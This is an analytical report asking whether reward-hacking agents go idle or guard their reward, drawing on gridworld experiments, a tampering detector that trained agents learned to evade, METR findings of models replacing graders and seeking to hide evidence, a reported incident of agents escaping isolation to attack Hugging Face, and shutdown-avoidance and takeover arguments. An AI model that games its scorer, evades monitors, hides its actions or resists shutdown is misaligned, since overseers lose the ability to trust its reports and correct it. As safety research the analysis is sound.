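A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow was indifferent to the interruptions. The difference comes from how they learn. A2C learns from the results of the policy it is following, so it finds that the direct route often ends badly. Rainbow estimates the value of each action separately. When the interruption overrides its move to the left and makes it move up into a wall, Rainbow records that moving up achieved nothing. Its estimate for moving left stays high, so it has no reason to visit the button. Leike and colleagues had to change their software slightly so that Rainbow recorded the overridden move this way.

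So an agent with only four moves can disable its off switch if its world contains a button it can step on. The result supports part of the protection view, but A2C was heading for the goal its designers had chosen, not guarding an exploit. It learned to use the button by experiencing interruptions in training, which doesn't require foresight.

Another of these worlds tests the effect of supervision by deducting 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only in episodes where a supervisor is present. The agent again had just four moves available, and both algorithms learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent.

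### Language models at the off switch

When Çağatan and Zhao gave the off-switch world to their four language models, the prompt again left out the reward and didn't explain the button. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the best hidden score, 41.27, and appeared to behave as the designers wanted, but its written reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption cell for an object to collect. It entered the cell and, after being interrupted, concluded that the object "must have been picked up".

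Çağatan and Zhao don't report how often the models pressed the button, but their average rewards allow an estimate. If half the episodes carried an interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking's overall reward of −1.64 means it averaged about −45 in those episodes. The same calculation gives between −47 and −49 for the other three models. An agent gets −50 if it fails to reach the goal in the 50 steps allowed, and about 39 if it presses the button and then reaches the goal. The averages therefore give no sign that any model regularly used the button to disable the interruption.

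This is weak evidence about whether the models would protect a reward. Nothing the models were shown indicated that they had one, and Çağatan and Zhao did not train any models in this world.

### A bucket that makes every tomato look watered

In the tomato-watering world, the agent gets a reward for each tomato plant that looks watered. On every step, each watered plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out, so an agent doing the task as intended has to keep walking from plant to plant. The world also contains a bucket. When the agent steps onto the bucket's cell, the bucket covers the agent's head and every plant looks watered.

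Both A2C and Rainbow learned to use the bucket. This counts as wireheading if the term includes an agent's control of its own sensors. Under the bucket, the agent's reward is already at its maximum, which the boat's never was. Its best policy is to stay there, as the idle view predicts. But nobody in this environment can take the bucket away, so the agent has nothing to guard against.

No world in the collection combines the bucket with a threat, but we can calculate how one would affect the agent's best choice. Suppose the bucket gives 1 point per step, someone removes it with a probability of 1 percent per step, and a button elsewhere makes the bucket's effect permanent. With γ = 0.99, staying under the bucket is worth about 50 points and a permanent effect is worth 100. The agent should go to the button if it is up to 34 steps away, even though it earns nothing on the way and could lose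 the bucket before it arrives. With γ = 0.9, staying is worth 9.2 points and a permanent effect 10, so the agent should stay even if the button is one step away.

The same agent could therefore look idle or protective, depending on its discount factor and on whether the world contains such a button. This calculation assumes the agent chooses optimally, but a trained agent might never discover the button.

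The language models again give weaker evidence. GPT-5-mini had an observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41, and GPT-4.1-mini had 10.72 and 3.64. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a smaller gap, with 7.78 and 3.78. Çağatan and Zhao consider the GPT models' gaps consistent with exploiting the false observations. But the models could see the plants change, so they may have stayed because the job looked finished, even if they had no tendency to pursue reward. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both measures, which suggests that it didn't use the bucket.

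### Rewards stored in movable blocks

Kumar and colleagues built REALab to remove the barrier between the agent and its reward. It is a three-dimensional simulation in which an agent walks around and collects apples. After each step, the software positions one of two blocks in the room so that the distance between them represents the reward, and the agent reads this distance.

The agent can push or carry the blocks like any other object. Moving the block that the software repositions corrupts only the next reading, but moving the other one, called the base block, makes every later reading wrong. For example, shifting the base block 12 units in the right direction adds 12 to the reward on every step, while a small apple adds 1 only once.

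Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained agents in a room with small apples and a locked door. A large apple behind the door was worth 10 points and ended the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reading was ever wrong by more than 10. The table gives their main results, with two values where they tested two learning algorithms.

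| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average points from apples |
|---|---|---|
| Reward read directly from the simulator | 6% | 14.8 |
| Reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Reward read from the blocks, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of each action, read from the blocks | 18% and 26% | 13.4 and 9.5 |
| Approval of a separately chosen action, read from the blocks | 6% and 12% | 13.7 and 11.9 |

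The first two agents had the same room and moves. The agent with a secure reward collected apples, and it disturbed the blocks in only 6 percent of episodes, presumably by accident. The agent whose reward came from the blocks went straight to them, carried them off and ignored the apples. Its observed returns were roughly 300 times as large as the other agent's. The experiment is good evidence that the secure reward channel, rather than a lack of moves, keeps ordinary game-playing agents from tampering.

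The approval agents show the effect of short-sightedness. Instead of a reward for each apple, they received a rating of each action that already accounted for its long-term consequences. They therefore learned with γ = 0 and had no reason to prepare for later tampering. They collected apples as intended until they came across a block, then moved it. The comparison is imperfect because these agents also received a different kind of feedback.

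Uesato and colleagues reduced tampering further by asking for approval of one action while the agent took another, with both chosen independently from the same policy. If the agent moved a block, the false rating applied to the other action, so on average training did not reinforce the tampering.

The tampering detector was a neural network that reduced the reward when it flagged possible tampering and ended the episode when it estimated the probability of tampering at above one half. It caught every episode with tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. But the agent that did train against it learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. This agent tampered without setting off the detector in 46 percent of episodes.

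This agent changed its behaviour to keep an illegitimate reward, which is closer to the protection view than anything in the game cases. The change came from training over many episodes, so it doesn't show that the agent would have anticipated a new threat. Uesato and colleagues averaged only two runs for most agents, and the ordinary agent's tampering rate varied by about 20 percent across three runs. All these experiments reset the world after each episode, so they don't test what an agent would do if its changes could last.

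### Why an optimal agent would keep its options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options available and avoid shutdown.

A world with three states, A, B and Off, shows the reasoning. The agent starts in A. It can stay there, move freely between A and B, or enter Off, which it can never leave. Each state gives a fixed reward on every step, so the agent does best by going to the state with the highest reward and staying there.

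There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three states, and Off gets the highest reward in two of them. The agent enters Off in those two cases and avoids it in the other four. If there were 99 other states within easy reach, Off would be best in only one case out of 100. The agent does not need to value survival for its own sake to avoid Off, because staying on lets it reach more states that might have the highest reward.

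The general proof uses the same kind of count, taken over every way of rearranging a given assignment of rewards to states. If avoiding shutdown leaves the agent with options that match those available after shutdown, plus others, then avoiding shutdown is optimal for most arrangements. The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe fully, rewards that depend only on the state, and a policy that is already optimal. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent values later rewards almost as much as immediate ones, since the extra options may be many steps away.

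One objection is that designers don't choose rewards by shuffling numbers among states. As in the earlier pit example, a penalty on every step can make entering Off immediately the best choice. Once the reward is known, it doesn't matter what proportion of other rewards would favour survival.

Another objection is that trained agents are often not optimal. Rainbow failed to disable the interruption in the off-switch world, even though doing so would have earned far more reward. Training selects among the policies an agent tries, and the training algorithm affects what the agent learns from them.

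Avoiding shutdown is also much weaker than resisting it. An agent whose best state is A stays in A and looks idle to an observer. It avoids Off only by not entering it. Predicting whether the agent would stop a person from switching it off requires a model that includes such a person and an action that would stop them, as the world with the button does.

### When extra resources are worth having

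In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model how an agent uses resources in a universe divided into regions. The agent cares about the final state of only some regions, but it can use resources from one region in another.

Suppose the agent doesn't care about a certain region but can build solar panels there that eventually produce more energy than it took to build them. If the agent has enough spare energy to start with, building them never makes its result worse. Its indifference to the region therefore gives it no reason to leave the region alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that, under very general assumptions, an intelligent agent will tend to seize all available resources.

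The extra energy has positive value only if the agent's best plan includes something that requires it. Otherwise, building the panels and leaving the region alone are equally good. An agent under the tomato bucket has no use for more energy unless the energy could help keep the bucket in place. The model also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each action will do and always chooses the best plan, which is far from how the game-playing agents worked.

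Most of the games had nothing comparable for agents to collect. The boat could not save points from the lagoon and spend them on a faster engine or more targets. In Q*bert, however, agents could earn extra lives with points and store them.

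## What reward-exploiting agents do on real computers

A language model working as an agent on a computer can write and run programs, change files and sometimes use the internet. The program that scores its work often runs on the same machine. The agent can therefore try things that the boat and the Atari agents could not, including changing how it is scored. If agents tend to go idle or guard a reward once they have secured it, the signs should be easier to see on a real computer than in a game.

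### Cheating on programming tasks

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 model cheated on tests of programming and AI research. METR is an AI safety organisation that evaluates language models. In one test, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scorer had already calculated the correct result for comparison, and o3's program found and returned that result. It also switched off a step that the scorer needed to measure running time, which made the program seem almost infinitely fast. In another test, o3 replaced the grading function with one that gave every solution a perfect score.

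METR calls all of these behaviors reward hacking. In the terms used for the game cases, copying the scorer's answer is a reward exploit, while disabling the timer and replacing the grader are closer to reward tampering.

o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of its runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which works out at roughly 30 percent of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated every time. METR suggests that this is because o3 could read the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, though those tasks may also have been harder. The true rates may be higher. When METR tried its two detection methods on the same runs by another model, each missed cases that the other found.

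Unlike the boat-racing agent, which had no concept of a race, o3 often seemed to recognise that it was cheating. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the graphics task fitted the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered yes. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. It still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. METR concedes that this prompt still looked contrived, and that o3 may have treated some tasks as games in which unusual solutions were part of the challenge.

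METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests, so its cheating is evidence of what earned reward in training. In one programming-contest task, o3 often tried to read an answer file that did not exist. These attempts could not have raised its score, but METR counted them as reward hacking because they looked like a habit from training.

A year later, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR gives no percentage and warns that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect the rate. It defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code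 that described the expected answer.

The cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's ability very hard to measure. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these figures robust.

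### Stopping when the episode ends

The agent usually finds a way round the test, submits its work and stops. This is weak evidence for the idle view, because submitting usually ends the episode and leaves the agent no further chance to act. The boat would also have looked idle if the game had ended when it hit its first target.

The reward in such a task typically arrives once, at the end, and many HCAST tasks score only 0 or 1. If an agent has a cheat that is certain to score 1 and its discount factor is γ = 0.99, submitting now is worth 1 and submitting 50 steps later is worth about 0.61. No reward follows the submission, so an agent that would act to protect a continuing reward has nothing to protect here and should submit as promptly as one that would go idle.

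The agent has something to protect only before it submits, and only if the scorer might reject the cheat. Suppose the chance of rejection is one half, and n steps of covering up would remove it. Covering up has an expected reward of γⁿ, compared with 0.5 for submitting at once. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the agent should be willing to take up to 68 steps to cover up. If the chance of rejection is only 10 percent, the limit falls to 10 steps. Without discounting, any number of steps is worthwhile. So an agent that protects its reward in this kind of task would probably do so by hiding how it got the answer.

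METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour, in incidents that OpenAI shared with METR. METR doesn't say what the model stood to lose in those cases, so they are weak evidence that it was protecting a reward.

Training can also accidentally teach a model to hide its cheating. In its 2025 post, METR warns that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, they also reward the cheating that the monitor misses. The block-moving agent that learned to evade its tampering detector is a small example.

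### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

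This behavior looks most like reward seeking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names reward hacking as a primary driver. It reports that complex cheating had become more common during a training run for the main model involved, and that the training then reinforced it. Many of the agents also had no honest way to succeed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

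Most of the agents already had the correct answer because they had found a way to work it out without doing the task. They had read that the scorer would also check how they got the answer, and they expected to fail that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so they could have submitted the answer and received full marks. Some instead kept working for days without improving their score.

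This complicates the idle view, because the reward was available but the agents did not know that, so they had no reason to stop. An agent can stop because its reward is secure only if it believes the reward is secure. In the gridworld with the bucket, the agent could at least see that every plant looked watered. On a real computer, the agent may have to guess how a hidden scorer works, and if it guesses wrong, it can keep working long after it has what it needs.

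The agents' behaviour also resembles protection, in the limited sense of the last calculation, because they expected the scorer to reject their answers and worked to prevent that. But METR found that whenever agents reasoned about disguising their actions, they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people, who are the threat in the protection view. When Hugging Face shut out the agents that were still running, two of the three whose reasoning METR quotes decided to wait. A large share of the agents had stopped a day earlier, probably because something outside the test had ended their runs, so nobody could see what they would have done next.

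Some of the agents' behaviour fits neither description. Some agents put their own tasks at risk to get information that might help the others, which makes little sense for an agent trying only to raise its own score. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together. Other agents refused to take part, including one that OpenAI quotes calling the attack "clearly unethical".

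OpenAI later found that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. The company is now also training models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible. If its future agents stop more often, that training will be a more likely explanation than a general tendency to go idle.

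### What else models learn from exploiting rewards

Training on exploits may change how a model behaves where the exploit is useless. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained language models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks with flaws that allowed cheating. The models learned to cheat, and then reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety research.

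Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the central experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, a model with public weights. They made the tests for 103 programming problems incorrect, so a correct program would fail. The model could still pass by making its program quit before the tests ran or by storing the expected outputs in it. The prompt described these tricks. Training lasted only 24 steps, and they repeated it five times for each condition.

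The measure of misalignment was an average of ten scores. Eight came from an automated auditor that tested the model in a range of invented situations. The other two came from scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a system for monitoring it from being introduced, or frame a colleague to gain more influence. Misalignment rose as the models began to cheat, but not in the runs where they never learned to. By the end of the runs, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time, and their average misalignment scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36.

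Jose and Stastny made a small change to the training prompt, telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this case. It still learned to cheat, but its misalignment score stayed close to that of models that had not learned to cheat. The Anthropic team had found the same. In another replication, which Jose and Stastny discuss, such prompts had no measurable benefit, so their effect may depend on the model or the training.

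Both groups of models had learned to collect the same reward in the same way, but they behaved differently elsewhere. What else an agent does after finding an exploit therefore depends partly on what it has learned about the kind of behaviour cheating is.

Jose and Stastny then tried teaching the model, before reinforcement learning, that cheating was acceptable. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents saying so, one of which opens with the boat driving in circles. The model began to praise reward hacking and defended it in debates. But after learning to cheat, it scored from 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, higher than the models not trained on the documents. Some of this misalignment was present before reinforcement learning began, mainly in the scenario about the monitoring system. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened a link between cheating and bad behaviour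 that the model had already learned from ordinary text.

In these runs, misalignment levelled off once the model was cheating all the time. Its reward was secure, so training had almost nothing left to reinforce, as with the models that graded themselves. Learning stopped, but the model kept acting on the habits it had already learned.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracks a measure of how far a model has learned to exploit the scorer in programming tasks. Across saved versions of the model, this measure accounted for 77 percent of the variation in misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. It also rose about 45 training steps before the misaligned answers did, which makes it useful as a warning sign. Neither result shows that learning to exploit the scorer causes the misaligned answers, because two unrelated trends can both rise during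 training and start at different times.

None of these experiments tests whether a model would protect its exploit. The scenario with the monitoring system comes closest, because the model can act against people who want to supervise it. But the model has no programming score to lose in that scenario, so if it resorts to blackmail, it is not protecting the reward it learned to collect.

### Repeating and waiting in simulated businesses

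Other language-model agents have stalled or repeated themselves even though they had plenty to do. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine. The agent could search the web, email suppliers, order stock and set prices. It started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, and was scored on its final net worth. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

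| Player | Average final net worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 16% |

On average, every model stopped selling before its run was over. o3-mini spent long periods waiting for the next day without restocking or writing to suppliers. To an observer, this might look as if the agent had made enough money and lost interest.

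The scoring system rules out that explanation as a form of reward-seeking, because each day of waiting cost $2 and earned nothing. The models that waited from one day to the next chose the most expensive way to stall. The quickest actions took five simulated minutes, so an agent that repeated one of them 2,000 times would have used up its run in about a simulated week and paid only about $14 in fees. It would have finished with roughly $486, which is above the average for four of the nine models.

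Misunderstandings explain some of these failures better. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet thought that an order had arrived when it hadn't, and so could not restock the machine. It also wrongly believed that ten days without a sale would end the business. It declared the business closed, then discovered that its account was still being charged the daily fee and tried to contact the FBI. The charge was legitimate, and the agent could have protected its money far better by waiting for the delivery and selling drinks, although the attempt to contact the FBI could look like defending its resources if taken alone.

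Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's working memory filled up. They do not identify a single cause, and the models they tested are now old.

Newer models still make mistakes of this kind. In one run of *AutoVend* (2026), a test in which agents run vending machines at several sites, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times in about a month. Some of the products had not sold at all in that time. The warehouse already held 2,158 usable units of one of them when the agent ordered another 80. In another run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid a visiting fee of 35 yuan to service a machine that had made about 5 yuan in gross profit since the previous day's visit.

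By the test used for the Atari loops, these were mistakes rather than exploits. The repeated orders tied up money in goods that nobody was buying, and the visit cost about 30 yuan more than the machine had made. Both look like poor planning. *AutoVend* presents them as examples and does not say how common they are.

Waiting can also be the right decision. In a third run, Kimi K3 tried to restock seven sites from a warehouse that held 4,701 units in total but too few of the products it requested. The system rejected all 49 requests, and the agent ended the day to wait for a delivery already on its way. It should have checked the stock first, but waiting was reasonable once the requests had failed.

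## Do the cases support the idle view?

The best-known statement of the idle view began as a joke. In 2018 the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach tweeted the "Lebowski theorem", which holds that a superintelligent AI won't bother with anything harder than hacking its reward function. The name comes from the easygoing hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. According to the blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, Bach was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had imagined an AI that turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Bach's AI would see how difficult that was and alter itself to stop caring about paperclips.

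The post also quotes an earlier fictional example from Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, in which clever machines work out whether it is easier to do a task or to get out of it. Some pretend to be stupid so that people will leave them in peace. Those machines do very little, but they deceive people to keep it that way, so they fit the protection view as well as the idle view.

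### Why easy reward might make an agent stop

The forum post *Artificial intelligence wireheading* also argues that if an agent's reward is a number in a computer's memory, the agent can increase it most quickly and surely by writing a larger number there. An AI clever enough to take over the world could do this too. The post concludes that advanced AI would usually fail by "bricking" itself, ignoring commands and losing interest in everything else. Its author claims no expertise and assumes that specialists have already considered and rejected the idea.

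In 2019 the researcher David Manheim used Bach's theorem to warn that moderate progress in AI safety could be worse than very little. He argued that an AI that can hack its reward has no need to become more intelligent, so hackable rewards could be a mild safeguard. Research that makes AI uninterested in tampering with its reward might remove that safeguard and allow a system to keep improving until it was dangerous.

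Words such as "bother" and "harder" suggest that the agent has a reason to avoid effort, but the return in reinforcement learning has no term for effort. Effort lowers the return only if the reward includes a penalty for it, like the point lost on every step of Boat Race, or if the extra work delays the reward. The theorem also covers only the agent's choice of task. It doesn't address what the agent does after the hack, which is where the idle view and the protection view differ.

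### Guarding a reward that is already at its maximum

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised this problem in reply to Manheim. He argued that an AI that had hacked its reward would want to stop its operators from shutting it down or undoing the hack, and that the only sure way to do that would be to take control of everything. If the AI didn't protect itself, its builders would switch it off and try another design, which would probably still be unsafe.

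The point about builders counts against the safety valve even if the idle view is usually right. Suppose nine designs in ten hack their reward and go idle, and builders keep trying new designs because they want a system that works. After ten attempts, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one design has not gone idle, and the builders will keep that design.

Another participant in the discussion suggested that an AI able to rewrite itself could find security more easily by altering its forecasts to always show a 100 percent chance of survival. Dai answered that the AI would judge this change using its current forecasts, which would show no gain in reward.

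The same participant gave a better example, a robot that rewrites its reward calculation to return a large number whatever happens. If the robot adds up rewards over time, it still has a reason to care about the world, because being switched off would end those rewards. A simulated walker with a survival bonus is in the same position.

Manheim then narrowed his claim, arguing that a system becomes superintelligent through training, so one that discovers an easy hack early might never get that far. Dai found this more plausible, but pointed out that people want AI to do useful work, so developers will close off the easy hacks whether or not safety researchers help.

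*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a list of research problems, had already warned that an agent with an easy source of reward "won't be inclined to stop". The boat's circling fits that warning, but it shows only that an agent will keep collecting a reward, not that it will defend one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the stronger claim that if an agent maximises the reward it expects from now until the end of time, its best policy includes preventing people from turning off its computer or stopping its tampering.

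That paper also argues that an AI expecting people to shut it down for tampering would wait, hiding its intentions, until it had a workable plan to take over. If so, the protection view predicts that a weak agent will show no resistance, at least if the agent is capable of such planning, so the view is hard to test.

### The magic box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) spell out the assumptions behind the protection view. In an article about their paper for The Conversation, they imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. An agent sees the number through a camera and receives it as its reward. Past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number the camera recorded, so the agent's experience fits either explanation of its reward equally well.

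The agent can test which explanation is right by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the box. The reward matches the number on the paper, so from then on the agent tries to control what the camera sees. Once the camera sees a 1, the reward can't go any higher, but the agent can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. Cohen and his co-authors argue that this would eventually leave no energy for people to live on.

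The argument rests on six assumptions. The table sets each beside what is known about the boat.

| Assumption about the agent | The boat in CoastRunners |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its world at least as well as a person | No sign of this |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts on the result | No sign of this |
| It has no strong initial bias against the idea that reward comes from the physical signal | Doubtful, since the game was all it ever saw |
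| It can test the two explanations cheaply | No known way to test them |
| Its actions are varied enough to make interference possible | Only key presses and mouse movements within a game |
| It can beat weaker agents in a contest | Nobody contested its reward |

Cohen accepts that the third assumption probably fails for an agent that has only seen chessboards. The idea that the world is a chessboard and winning brings reward is much simpler than the idea that a computer somewhere on Earth simulates chess and stores the reward in its memory. He expects the assumption to hold more often for agents that do useful work in the real world. He also notes that the fourth assumption is weaker for a short-sighted agent, because an experiment takes up a larger share of the time it cares about.

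The argument therefore doesn't predict that the boat or an Atari agent would guard its reward, so their failure to do so isn't evidence against the argument.

Whether an agent would keep guarding its reward forever also depends on what it gives up to do so. In the earlier tomato bucket example, with γ = 0.99, a 1 percent chance of losing the reward on each step cut its value from 100 points to about 50. Reducing that chance to 0.1 percent raises the value to 91, and reducing it to 0.01 percent raises it to 99. Each further reduction adds less value than the one before, but it always adds some.

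An agent that keeps collecting its reward while it does other things loses nothing by building another wall around the camera, so even a tiny gain is reason enough to build it. An agent that has to stay in place to collect, like the one under the tomato bucket, loses a point for every step it spends elsewhere. It should ignore a threat of 0.01 percent, because removing that threat is worth slightly less than one point, but it could still act against larger threats.

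### Habits instead of a wish for reward

Both views assume that a trained agent wants reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) disputes this, arguing that reward in training strengthens whatever processes in the agent led to it, and that these need not include any thought of reward.

His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The presses strengthen the robot's habits of noticing trash, picking it up and putting it away. Even if the robot later works out what the button does, it has no reason to press it, because training never strengthened a desire for button presses. An intelligent robot might even avoid the button, since pressing it would turn the robot into one that no longer put trash away.

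Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. The boat chose points over finishing, but that doesn't show it was a reward optimizer. It could earn points only by hitting targets, so training it to get points also trained it to hit targets. An experimenter could test which it had learned to pursue by switching off the score after training and stopping further learning. If the boat kept circling, it would be following a habit. Clark and Amodei mention no such test.

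Turner's argument weakens the protection view because it implies that the agent has no motive to guard its reward, but it doesn't imply that the agent would stop. A boat in the habit of circling would keep circling. A language model that habitually cheats may do so even when it has nothing to gain, as OpenAI's o3 seemed to do when it looked for an answer file that didn't exist.

The argument doesn't show that such an agent is harmless either. Turner includes a remark by the researcher Quintin Pope that an AI might want control of the button to stop people from changing its values. Pope calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking, but either motive could lead the AI to keep people from pressing the button.

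Some of the game cases fall outside Turner's argument, which covers *policy-gradient* methods. These methods adjust a network directly so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Murphy's program instead searched for button presses that would raise its numbers, so it pursued a stand-in for reward every time it chose a move.

Turner also sets aside mathematical proofs that some algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest return. These proofs assume that the agent tries everything, which would soon destroy it in the real world. But in a game it can die and restart thousands of times, so agents in games are more likely to discover a hack like the tomato bucket than Turner expects real-world agents to be.

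Cohen replies with an example. Suppose an agent faces one unfamiliar video game after another and plays each 50 times. To do well, it must work out what produces reward in each game and then pursue it, which amounts to seeking reward deliberately. One objection is that the agent might pursue the score for another reason, as a person who enjoys winning might. Cohen responds that the deeper reason doesn't affect what the agent will do. That seems right while playing is the only way to score, but it may be wrong once the agent can fake the score, because someone who enjoys winning might not want a fake win.

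Turner thinks that people learn their values largely through reward in the brain, yet most don't pursue that reward no matter what they must give up. Cohen objects that people are born with many desires that don't come from reward, so human behavior is a poor guide to the behavior of an agent whose goals come only from reward.

Language models complicate Turner's case because their training data includes text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen thoughts about reward that the model already has. Turner left open in 2022 whether this would happen. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then, but he still doesn't expect training to produce it spontaneously.

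### Satisfying an agent on purpose

Developers could also try to design an agent that is content with easy reward. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes giving an AI the unintended things it wants if they are cheap to provide, as long as nobody catches it undermining its developers. The AI would still have work to do, but less reason to cheat or seize control.

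For example, developers could promise a score-seeking AI a score of 1 on every task, with a small bonus for good work. Suppose the promised score is worth 99 percent of the best outcome the AI could get by taking over, and the AI is 90 percent confident that the developers will keep their promise. Taking over then makes sense only if the chance of success is above about 89 percent (0.99 × 0.9). If the AI's confidence falls to 50 percent, the threshold falls to about 50 percent.

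The AI in this example cooperates because it compares the promised reward with what it could secure for itself. That is different from losing interest in the world, which the idle view predicts. A strong enough AI could still decide to take over, and Redwood Research accepts that the method would not remain safe once AIs were vastly more powerful than people.

Satisfying an AI could also make it work less hard or give its other goals more influence. If 90 percent of its motivation is easy to satisfy and 10 percent is a dangerous ambition, satisfying the first part leaves little to compete with the ambition. In two informal trials, Claude Opus 4.6 largely denied having the kind of preferences the proposal describes. This is weak evidence, because a model may have reasons not to reveal its preferences.

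The proposal works only if the AI cheats because it wants a high score, which Turner doubts. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* concedes that reward hacking is likely to be "rote and reflexive" when it arises naturally. In that case, promising the AI full marks would not stop it from cheating, just as giving the boat a million points would probably not have stopped it.

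Redwood Research therefore suggests that, before reinforcement learning begins, developers teach a model to want a high score on its current task. Training might then strengthen this desire instead of a collection of reflexes or a more dangerous goal, and developers could later satisfy it by guaranteeing the maximum score. The organisation says it is running experiments but has not yet reported results. If the plan works, it will show that developers can build a satisfiable agent, but not that agents become idle by themselves when reward is easy to get.

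### From lever-pressing rats to guarded reward

In *Can artificial intelligence become addicted?* (2021), Moynihan and Sandberg compare the circling boat to the rats in James Olds's brain-stimulation experiments of the 1950s. A longer version of the article, The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies*, ends with Bostrom's conjecture that a highly capable AI that could reward itself directly might devote all its abilities to "reducing the risk of future disruption". Moynihan and Sandberg point out that such an AI, unlike a human addict, might not fall into an unproductive stupor.

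Like the boat, the rats were busy. Olds and Peter Milner reported 1,920 lever presses an hour, or about one every two seconds. None of the rats died in the original experiments, but a 1971 study appeared to show that animals would starve themselves for the stimulation.

A rat that planned ahead for more stimulation would have stopped to eat, because it couldn't press the lever once it had starved. The starving rats neither went idle nor protected their reward, and their behaviour fits Turner's account of strengthened habits better than either view.

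The comparison with rats supports the idea that an easy reward can lead an agent to neglect everything else. Bostrom's conjecture requires an agent that also foresees threats and plans against them, and neither the rats nor the boat showed any sign of doing so. Moynihan and Sandberg treat the conjecture as speculative.

### Was the Tetris pause idleness or self-protection?

The Tetris pause could support either view. The program left the game unfinished and did nothing visible afterwards, which looks idle. But it paused just before it would have lost, and pausing prevented the loss.

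The timing of the pauses fits self-protection better than idleness. An agent that stops because its reward is secure should stop when it is doing well, but Murphy's program paused when it was about to lose. The program also had to keep choosing to stay paused. In Bubble Bobble, it resumed play when its prospects improved, which it would not have done if it had stopped pursuing its objective.

But the program couldn't have been protecting itself from Murphy, because none of the numbers it tracked represented a person who might close the emulator. It also had no general aim of surviving, since in other games it jumped into pits when dying set it back only a little.

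The theorem by Turner, Smith and colleagues doesn't explain the pause either, because it concerns optimal policies and this program played far from optimally. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies similar reasoning to agents that maximise their long-run average reward, and concludes that they would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible". The Tetris program could press Start to keep the game from ending, but it had no way to stop Murphy from deactivating it.

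Pausing also made further defence unnecessary, since no piece could fall until the game resumed. An agent that has removed every threat it can detect will look idle from then on, so an observer can't tell from its inactivity whether it has stopped responding to threats or has none left to deal with.

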